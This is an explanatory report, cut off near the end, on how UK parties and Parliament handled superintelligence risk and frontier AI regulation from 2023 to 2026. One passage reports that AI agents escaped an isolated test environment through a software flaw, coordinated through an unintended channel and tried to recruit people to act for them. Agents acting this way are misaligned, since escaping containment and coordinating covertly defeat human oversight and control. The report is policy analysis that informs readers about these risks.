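# UK political parties on superintelligence risk and binding frontier AI law, 2023–2026

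## Background, and the Conservative record from the Bletchley summit to opposition

Superintelligence is AI that would surpass humans across all or nearly all intellectual tasks, though bills, speeches and campaigns define it differently. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Since 2023 British politicians have argued over whether to put those companies under binding regulation, meaning legal duties enforceable by penalty. The Conservatives governed until July 2024 and Labour has governed since, first under Keir Starmer and now under Andy Burnham. Ministers of both parties have acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control, but neither party has passed a law binding the companies that develop it.

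Much of the argument goes back to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The Center said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not propose a law, which probably helped it attract so many signatories.

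An Act of Parliament needs the agreement of the Commons and the Lords, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. It announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session. Backbench MPs and peers can bring private members' bills, and the Ten Minute Rule lets an MP propose one in a short speech, but few of these become law unless ministers find time for them. A government that does not want a frontier AI law can therefore normally prevent one by leaving it out of the King's Speech, and rarely has to vote one down.

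### The white paper and the taskforce

Rishi Sunak's government set out its first position in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament on 29 March, two months before the extinction statement. The government left AI to existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and asked them to apply five shared principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. Unlike the EU, it planned neither a new AI law nor a new regulator, as Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* noted at the time. The only binding measure the law firm Wiggin identified was a possible statutory duty on regulators to consider the principles, when parliamentary time allowed.

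The new principles were not binding, but the regulators kept their existing binding powers. This approach regulates AI where it is used, which makes sense for most AI. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans already answers to a financial regulator, which knows more about lending than any AI agency would. But the company that trained the model answered to no regulator for what the model might be capable of, and the possible statutory duty would have fallen on the regulators, not on that company.

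On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The remedies they discussed were voluntary measures that the laboratories were considering. All three executives signed the extinction statement the following week.

Ministers had promised a taskforce on foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) in the spring Budget, and gave it £100 million. Under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, it turned towards testing the most powerful models for dangerous abilities, and it became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It soon had respected researchers, but it had no legal power to make anyone hand over a model. It relied instead on the three laboratories' promise of early or priority access for safety research, which Sunak had announced that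 June.

### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

The fullest statement of the Conservative position is the speech Sunak gave at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) published the government's analysis of the dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and fraudsters. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely through what he called "super intelligence". He read out the extinction statement in full. He also told the public that this risk was not something to lose sleep over, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that because the developers themselves were warning of it, leaders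 had a duty to act even if it was unlikely.

Sunak said that only the AI companies were testing their models for safety, that they did not always understand what those models might become able to do, and that competition pushed them to build the best ones fastest. He argued that they should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. But he announced that Britain would not "rush to regulate", citing a general presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

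Sunak's argument against rushing to legislate is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. A statute has to name what it covers and what counts as a breach, and in 2023 nobody in Whitehall could measure whether a given model was dangerous. Sunak pointed out that each new wave of models would be better trained and have more computing power behind it, so a law aimed at one wave might miss the next. Building the state's own expertise first would improve any later law, and Britain would stay attractive to investors in the meantime. Sunak boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen the country for their European headquarters, and he expected a reputation for safety to bring in more jobs. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he added, when answering questions afterwards, that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well. The CBI (2023), the main employers' lobby, welcomed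 the refusal to rush, but it also asked for effective governance straight away and not only for leadership on "frontier" dangers.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called Sunak's picture of a technology nobody understands "overly bleak", since researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. This is a strong argument against delaying regulation of discrimination or opaque decisions, but a weaker one for superintelligence, where the ignorance was real and the companies shared it. The weaker point in Sunak's case was his remedy, which depended on the companies agreeing to have their models assessed, although he had said they could not be left to assess those models themselves.

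The main part of that remedy was a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would examine and test new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. The taskforce became the institute in November 2023, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute, also AISI, in 2025. Ministers created it as a unit inside the science department, without an Act of Parliament, so it had no statutory powers or protection.

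The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration together with the EU. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, intentional or not, and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration was a diplomatic success for a first international text on the subject, and Sunak had taken some criticism at home for inviting China. But it placed no duty on any company and no enforceable duty on any state. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers made a voluntary agreement that governments should help to test new models before and after release. Sunak had also proposed an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science body, and the summit commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science.

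In the only King's Speech of Sunak's premiership, five days after the Bletchley summit ended, the government promised continued international leadership on safe AI. It announced a bill on self-driving vehicles but none on frontier models.

### The promise to legislate later

The government came closest to accepting a law in February 2024, when it replied to the consultation on its white paper. DSIT's reply, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, departed from the white paper by accepting that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It said Britain might act if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, ministers lost confidence that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Any new duty would have to be narrowly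 targeted and avoid undue damage to innovation and competition.

That was a real concession, and it turned "not yet" into something like a test, though a loose one. The department set no date or measurable threshold, and ministers alone would decide whether the conditions had been met.

In May 2024 sixteen companies made further promises at a follow-up summit that Britain hosted jointly with South Korea. They undertook to publish their methods for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they would set themselves. The second promise is the most demanding that British ministers have obtained from the industry, but no court could enforce it. Sunak called a general election the day after the companies made these promises. The Conservative manifesto offered more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, partly to support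 research into safe AI, but did not pledge binding duties on frontier developers. Labour, which did pledge them, won the election.

Critics of the voluntary approach point to what the institute cannot do. A guest commentary from RUSI, a defence and security think tank, praises the institute as world-leading but notes that it only does research and tests companies' models on a voluntary basis, and could not protect Britain if someone, at home or abroad, built a superintelligent system. The commentary proposes that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its soil and then lead other countries in the same direction.

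Defenders can point to the institute's results. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a minister in the Labour government that inherited it. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, another Labour minister said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings (Hansard, 2026). The crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a small group of partners that spring, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Britain got that access without a law, and a hostile one might have made it harder to get.

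The record supports Sunak's bet that a competent tester would be welcome. It provides little evidence about the case that worries the critics, in which the institute finds something alarming and the company wants to release the model anyway. Nobody in government could then forbid the release on the institute's evidence. Tarassenko himself concluded from the Mythos episode that a future government could repurpose the institute or close it overnight, because it is only a unit in a department.

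### In opposition

Kemi Badenoch became Conservative leader in November 2024. The party appears to have no stated policy on superintelligence, as none from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. Its general line on AI regulation has to be pieced together from her remarks and from front-bench speeches in the Lords.

Badenoch's approach to AI emphasises growth. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reported her speech to a Westminster conference on 6 July 2026, in which she compared AI to the internet of the early 1990s and warned against regulating so heavily that "the companies don't even come here in the first place". She wanted cheaper energy for data centres, having claimed that British industry pays four times the American price. "The cat's out of the bag," she said. "We can't control it." She was talking about the spread of an industry, so it would be unfair to read the remark as indifference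 to machines escaping human control. It still contrasts sharply with Sunak's promise to keep people safe. The commercial stakes are large, since AI companies raised $12.6 billion in Britain in the first half of 2026, almost three quarters of all venture capital invested in the country.

The Lords front bench has engaged more directly with the risk. Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's minister for AI, spoke for the opposition in a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI controllable. He named three requirements (Hansard, 2026): an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at human level); co-ordination between countries, because the hardware, data and skills behind any major system are spread around the world; and a practical account of what aligning AI with human goals means and how to enforce it. He conceded that the technology was moving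 faster than anyone had expected and that some countries and organisations had more incentive to go fast than to go safely, but he did not ask for a British statute.

Lord Markham, closing for the Conservatives in the June debate, accepted controls on particular harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or pass on knowledge of biological weapons. He opposed broader restrictions because he saw "a winner-takes-all world". Unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same rules, he argued, a country that restrained itself would be at the mercy of those that did not, as the Aztecs had been when they faced a small Spanish army with better technology. He preferred to keep the institute and make each regulator responsible for AI in its own field.

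This argument supports the same policy as Sunak's 2023 speech, but for a different reason. Sunak wanted to wait because the government did not yet understand the models well enough. He expected testing to gradually fix that, and his government had accepted that binding rules would follow. Markham's reason is rivalry between states, which testing cannot remove. If he is right, Britain should never bind frontier developers alone, however well it comes to understand their models. But such rivalry is also the usual argument for an international agreement, and Camrose, who wants Britain to lead on global standards, has not explained what Britain would offer to sign.

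Some Conservatives are unhappy with the party's line. Lord Holmes has long pressed for an AI bill, and some former ministers have signed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding regulation. In February, Fletcher (2026) complained in *Broad church conservatism can't handle AI*, published on the website ConservativeHome, that the party had yet to define what it stood for. He described two options. One would need a drastic overhaul of the state. The other was to admit that Britain is unlikely to lead an AI revolution and to manage it instead, protecting jobs and regulating where necessary. He considered the second option a perfectly respectable Conservative position, provided someone stated it clearly.

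Sunak, still an MP, remains cautious about regulating AI. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords in June 2026 that he had advised against Britain being a "first mover" the week before, though her account is second-hand and the original remark has not been found. In an interview from around the same time, *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), he worried that public distrust would deprive the West of the benefits of AI because the technology would be "regulated or banned or just not adopted". He now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and Elliott describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That is a reason to treat his advice with care, though he had already resisted early regulation while in office. He regretted not talking to the country more about the coming change when he was prime minister, but he did not wish he had legislated. He also noted that Starmer had largely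 followed his hands-off approach.

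## Labour's pledge of binding regulation and the bill that did not come

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The government has since legislated on deepfakes but has not introduced a bill to regulate the AI companies.

The commitment weakened almost as soon as Labour took office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers announced no AI bill and promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording "somewhat more tentative". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said on 26 July that the government was still committed to legislating and would shortly open a consultation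 on its proposals.

Ministers planned a short bill. It would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, and Tech Monitor describes it as narrowly aimed at large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Kyle had also said that Labour would make the laboratories release their safety data. These measures would have turned the voluntary access that Rishi Sunak negotiated into a legal duty. Neither account mentions a power to block the release of a model that did badly, so the bill might have required tests without setting out what should happen after them.

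### The delays

Ministers first held back in late 2024. One source told the Guardian that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case it made Britain less attractive to AI companies. A senior Labour source told the paper that there were still "no hard proposals", according to Computing. The two accounts could both be true, since a department can draft a bill that ministers never agree on.

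By late February 2025 the government had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January, and ministers wanted to align with his administration and feared a backlash from it. That fear was reasonable, because most of the companies the bill would have bound are American. But it also meant the timing of a British safety law now depended partly on opinion in Washington.

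In June 2025 Kyle postponed legislation again, this time by at least a year, in favour of a wider bill covering both safety and copyright. The government was then in a stand-off with the Lords over a separate data bill, which would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the artists who backed the campaign against it. A government source said the AI bill could be a "vehicle" for a solution. Combining the issues may have helped the government manage Parliament, but it tied a fairly simple testing duty to a bitter and largely unrelated dispute. Tech Monitor reported the delay alongside a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 88% of the public wanted the government to be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

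Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, used the occasion to point out in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) that the consultation Kyle had promised "shortly" had not appeared after more than a year. She had asked in a written question when it would appear, and the reply gave no date. Lord Vallance, the science minister, had meanwhile repeated Kyle's July 2024 commitment word for word. Olney also recalled Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs.

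The government did not introduce the wider bill either. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but Jones found no mention of an AI bill. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had also worked on making pre-release testing compulsory, but that the work lapsed in his last months in office.

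Ministers gave a different reason each time, citing concerns first about investment, then about the United States, and then about copyright. None of them argued publicly that the original proposal was wrong in principle. A minister in the next government first made that argument in December 2026.

### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science and technology department. Science went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Narayan, the AI minister, got a seat at the Cabinet table. But Khan (2026) recalls in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham has said he needed persuading that AI should have its own Cabinet minister.

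Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each reported cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026) described the cases to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*. One agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had co-ordinated over several days through an unintended channel. Some had tried to get people to act for them in the real world.

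Narayan said that every case arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He also said that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If both statements are right, the failure lay much more with the people running the agents than with the organisations the agents reached. Yet the government's main legislative response, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mostly places duties on organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals and water companies. Narayan also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents.

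In the same month Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, as UnHerd (2026) reported, but ministers declined to back it. Narayan instead set out further measures on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", without defining the term, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, and argued that earlier laws against child labour had achieved little because the state had nobody able to enforce them. This is a good argument for expertise, but the Factory Act also gave its inspectors the right to enter mills and enforce its rules, and the institute has no such right.

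The accompanying written statement, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, shows how much the institute still depends on goodwill. Ministers had worked for several weeks with the laboratories and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in the government's own software, after two pilots found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. He was more cautious about new law, saying that ministers were "considering" how the cyber bill might cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records his advice to the companies: "if you cannot adequately control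 the risks, do not release the system."

A week later the government did table an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. In an opinion piece hostile to the amendment, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly than the government does. Smith argues that if an energy company relies on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect it, require tests and impose penalties, wherever in the world it was based. Even on that reading, the law would cover developers because of who their customers were, and it might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service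 used.

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", when AI systems could improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had briefed him on the risk in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how those risks are managed; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's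 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

The first three guardrails resemble what a frontier AI law would require, but Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Khan objected the next day that "principles are not laws".

| Measure | Date (2026) | Does it bind a frontier developer in law? |
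|---|---|---|
| £115 million for biosecurity and incident response | 7 September | No, it pays for work inside government |
| Institute's testing of new models before release | Confirmed 12 October | No, the companies agree to it |
| Planning for incidents involving AI agents | 12 October | No |
| AI amendment to the cyber bill | 19 October | Not yet, and its reach is disputed |
| Four guardrails | 30 November | No |
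| AI Cabinet committee | 30 November | No, it co-ordinates ministers |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | No, unless Parliament later legislates to apply it |

### The claim that copyright law already forbids it

Narayan also argued at Labour's conference in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's leading models. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

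John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law" on copyright (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer may lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how hard and expensive it would be to license enough material. A developer that trains without permission risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

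Getty Images' case against Stability AI shows a further gap. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, describes it as the closest British courts have come to testing the question. Getty had alleged that Stability copied its pictures to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of the claim. A company can therefore avoid the supposed ban by training its model abroad, as the American laboratories mostly do.

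Even as a practical description, the claim will not stay accurate for long, because Narayan's own party had been working to remove both of the obstacles he relied on. Labour tried to relax the copyright rules in 2025, and it has set up AI Growth Zones to make large data centres quicker to build. Narayan is probably right that nobody will train a frontier model from scratch in Britain soon, and that weakens the case for a law that only forbids building one there. It does not affect the case for a law about models that foreign companies build abroad and sell to British customers, and the manifesto pledge would matter mostly for those models.

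### Reynolds's case against a national law

On 6 December Reynolds gave the government's fullest defence of having no such law. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that if Britain legislated it might have "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds thought no single country could pass such a law, since much of the race was between the United States and China. He thought that having rules but nobody to regulate would be as bad as having every company present and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, also reports his remark that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear.

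The government's delay reflects more than a wish to please American companies. British businesses and public bodies depend on models they cannot replace with domestic ones. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The government's own pilots showed that the models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders fix them, so a country that lost access for even a few months could be less safe during that time. Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American models, which provides much of what ministers know about the danger. For example, the institute recently found that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. If a testing law led the companies to stop sharing models early, Britain might know less about upcoming models despite having a legal right to examine them.

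Reynolds prefers to regulate AI at the point of use. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) describes him as relying on oversight by sector, which is close to what Sunak's white paper proposed in 2023. This approach has the same merits as it did then, and it works on foreign models as well as British ones. But an agent that escapes from a test environment does not belong to any sector, and all the incidents that Narayan reported in September arose before anyone had put the models to ordinary use.

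Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about the law, since countries routinely set safety conditions for cars and medicines made elsewhere, and foreign manufacturers must meet them or give up the market. Reynolds's claim that no one country could pass such a law is therefore too strong. He can still argue that AI companies might choose to give up the British market, but he would need evidence for that.

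Limited evidence comes from research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites to warn against regulation. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has a binding AI Act. Companies therefore hold back some models from Britain even though it has no frontier law, and they still release the great majority in the EU. The gap of four percentage points does not suggest a general withdrawal. The comparison is rough, however, because data protection and other rules may account for some of the delays, and the absence of one major model could matter more than that of ten minor ones. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power.

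Reynolds's argument is stronger on early access than on access to products. A law on sales gives Britain leverage over a company only when the company wants to sell there. The company could release a model in America first and submit it to the institute months later without breaking any British rule. Ministers would then lose the advance warning they value most. A badly designed testing law is therefore most likely to delay the institute's access to models, with a smaller chance that British customers lose the models altogether. A law could reduce that risk by accepting tests that a company had already agreed to elsewhere, or by leaving the voluntary arrangement in place and adding a duty to report incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Byrne's committee, lists compulsory incident reporting, statutory access to models and a power to stop dangerous ones among the gaps in British law.

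Byrne's conditions on sale would not directly control what a laboratory does inside its own buildings in San Francisco, and a system could escape control during training, before anyone in Britain could buy it. Parliament could require evidence of safe development as a condition of sale, but a company that kept its most powerful model for internal use would not have to provide it. The government is right that Britain needs other countries' help to address that risk.

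Burnham's international route is meant to supply them. The United States and China are both in the G20, and Britain will set its agenda for a year and has an institute that other governments respect. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports using Britain's G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs both countries on board. That condition is demanding, given that Labour shelved a modest testing bill in 2025 partly because it feared Washington's reaction. G20 agreements are also not legally binding, so even if the Manchester Compact succeeds, each country will still have to legislate to impose its terms on companies. Labour has not yet published a bill that would do so in Britain.

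## Bills and debates in the Lords and Commons

Backbenchers and peers have made three kinds of proposal without waiting for ministers. The first is a general AI law, which would cover the technology wherever people use it, from recruitment to medicine. The second would place duties only on frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable models. The third would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligence. A politician can consistently support one of these and reject another. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who wants AI regulated well, told the Lords in June 2026 that banning it would be "a really bad idea". Ministers have sometimes responded to questions about one proposal by arguing against another.

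### A general AI law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and explained it clause by clause at its second reading in March 2024 (Hansard). The bill would create an AI authority, which he said would not be a "huge, cumbersome regulator". The authority would mainly check whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI, and identify the gaps. Holmes gave the example of a job applicant who is rejected by shortlisting software and has nowhere obvious to complain.

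The bill would also write the principles of Rishi Sunak's white paper into law. Companies would need an "AI responsible officer", though in a start-up this could be part of someone's job. They would have to label products and services that involve AI and tell the authority what third-party data and intellectual property they had used. Other clauses provide for supervised trials of new products, public consultation, and regulations creating offences and fines.

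Frontier developers would have to disclose their data like everyone else, but Holmes described no power for the authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. He said the Bletchley summit had dealt with safety and Parliament now needed to address "all the other elements of AI already impacting people's lives".

One Conservative colleague called the bill "a heroic first shot". He had searched the government's papers for a list of Britain's regulators and what each one regulates but had not found one, although the government's policy relied on those regulators. Sunak's ministers still wanted to wait and did not adopt the bill, which fell at the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no version of the text after that first reading.

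Holmes tried again on 4 June 2026 with a short debate on the case for a cross-sector bill, which showed how divided his own party is. According to Hansard, Lord Harper would accept a brief law directing existing regulators to apply shared principles but, like Lord Markham, opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton opposed new rules altogether, because large companies can afford compliance departments and start-ups cannot. He would rather negotiate a framework with the United States and build it into trade agreements. Young's point about start-ups is a reasonable objection to Holmes's bill, which would cover companies of every size, but it has little force against a law that covers only the few companies at the frontier.

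Lord Black, the deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, argued on the other side that big technology companies do not flee from proportionate regulation. As proof, he cited Google's announcement the day before that it would give publishers more control over how it uses their work, after the competition regulator imposed conditions on its search business. This is some evidence, but Google had a large search business in Britain to protect, and a laboratory deciding where to send an unreleased model has less to lose.

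Baroness Lloyd, the minister, defended regulation at the point of use and said the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe AI innovation. Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the most important principle, which did not answer his question. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also called for a comprehensive bill with a new statutory oversight system (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026).

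### Duties on frontier developers

Several speakers in the June debate wanted something narrower than Holmes did. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said that regulating AI at the point of use misses risks that arise while a company is developing a model. He said Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from the public, but a company more interested in profit might have released it. Baroness Alexander, also a Labour peer, asked whether the government would require high-risk models to be tested before release. She said President Trump had just imposed such a requirement by executive order, although Lord Taylor, a non-affiliated peer, described the American scheme as voluntary. If Alexander was right, Labour had less reason to fear that a British testing law would offend Washington.

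Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, proposed a private member's bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, but it was not drawn in the ballot that gives some peers' bills priority. The bill would have given the institute legal functions in testing advanced models before and after release, and in advising the government and Parliament. Anthropic puts the probability that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028 at above 50%, and Tarassenko wants the institute to be able to advise by then on whether AI designed by AI is safe to use or whether Britain should ban it. Ministers could act on the advice through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament by regulation.

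His proposal would do more to protect the institute from a hostile government than to bind the companies. He did not mention requiring developers to hand over their models. That makes the bill easier to reconcile with ministers' fear of losing early access, but an independent institute would still need the companies' permission to test their models.

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers order data centres in Britain to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the amendment's text, defines superintelligence in that document as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". No record of a vote on the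 amendment has been found.

The power to shut down data centres would be useful if a dangerous system were running only on British machines. It could not stop a model running in an American data centre, or one that had already copied itself abroad. Shutting down a large data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on it, so ministers might hesitate too long in an emergency.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, argued that the government's hope of getting Britain to adopt AI widely was linked to the public's demand for regulation. MPs cannot vote on the subject of a Westminster Hall debate, so the government did not risk a defeat.

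### The Lords debates on superintelligence

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. Twelve peers, six of them Conservatives, spoke before the minister. Nearly all were worried, but fewer asked for a ban.

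Hansard shows Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, supporting a prohibition until somebody knows how to control such systems. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, but thought his five-year window for action might be too long. Baroness Ritchie of Labour and the non-affiliated Baroness Foster asked instead for a regulatory framework. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that Labour's stalled promise left companies preparing for heavy rules that might never come. Harding wanted an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on embryo research in the 1980s, which produced a limit of 14 days on experiments. That limit has lasted 40 years. She pointed out that the institute studies what models can do, but nobody is responsible for deciding what they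 should be allowed to do.

Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted that advanced AI had become a matter of national security and said that ministers were preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He mentioned a project of up to £15 million to research ways of keeping advanced AI under control, but did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests. He said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and that he personally thought it would be very difficult to write one AI bill covering everything. That difficulty is an argument against a law like Holmes's, but not against the prohibition Fairfax had asked for, which would cover only one kind of system.

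On 26 January a minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligence.

In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones argued that superintelligence would have to be regulated during development. He defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain, and said regulators could not control how people used such a system because nobody could control the system itself. His conclusion follows if a superintelligent system would resist control. It does not depend on knowing when one will arrive, so the minister's doubts about feasibility do little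 to answer it.

Clement-Jones was less convincing on whether countries would agree. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years. In fact, about two dozen countries signed at the start, and ratification became universal only in 2009. Manufacturers could also replace the chemicals the treaty restricted, whereas AI companies trying to build superintelligence have no obvious substitute for it. Clement-Jones acknowledged that the United States had rejected moratoria.

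Lloyd began the government's reply with AI's potential for science and economic growth (Parallel Parliament). The government has not adopted a moratorium. On 3 February Leong listed the bodies through which Britain was working on shared safety standards, including the G7, the G20 and the United Nations (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such standards would make AI development safer, but Hunt was asking for it to stop.

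### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule. He told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that no one knew how to control it, as reported in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI had drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

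ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes almost identical words from the bill that Sobel introduced. The definition does not mention intelligence, and a court can examine what a system could do to the police more easily than it can decide whether the system is cleverer than all humans.

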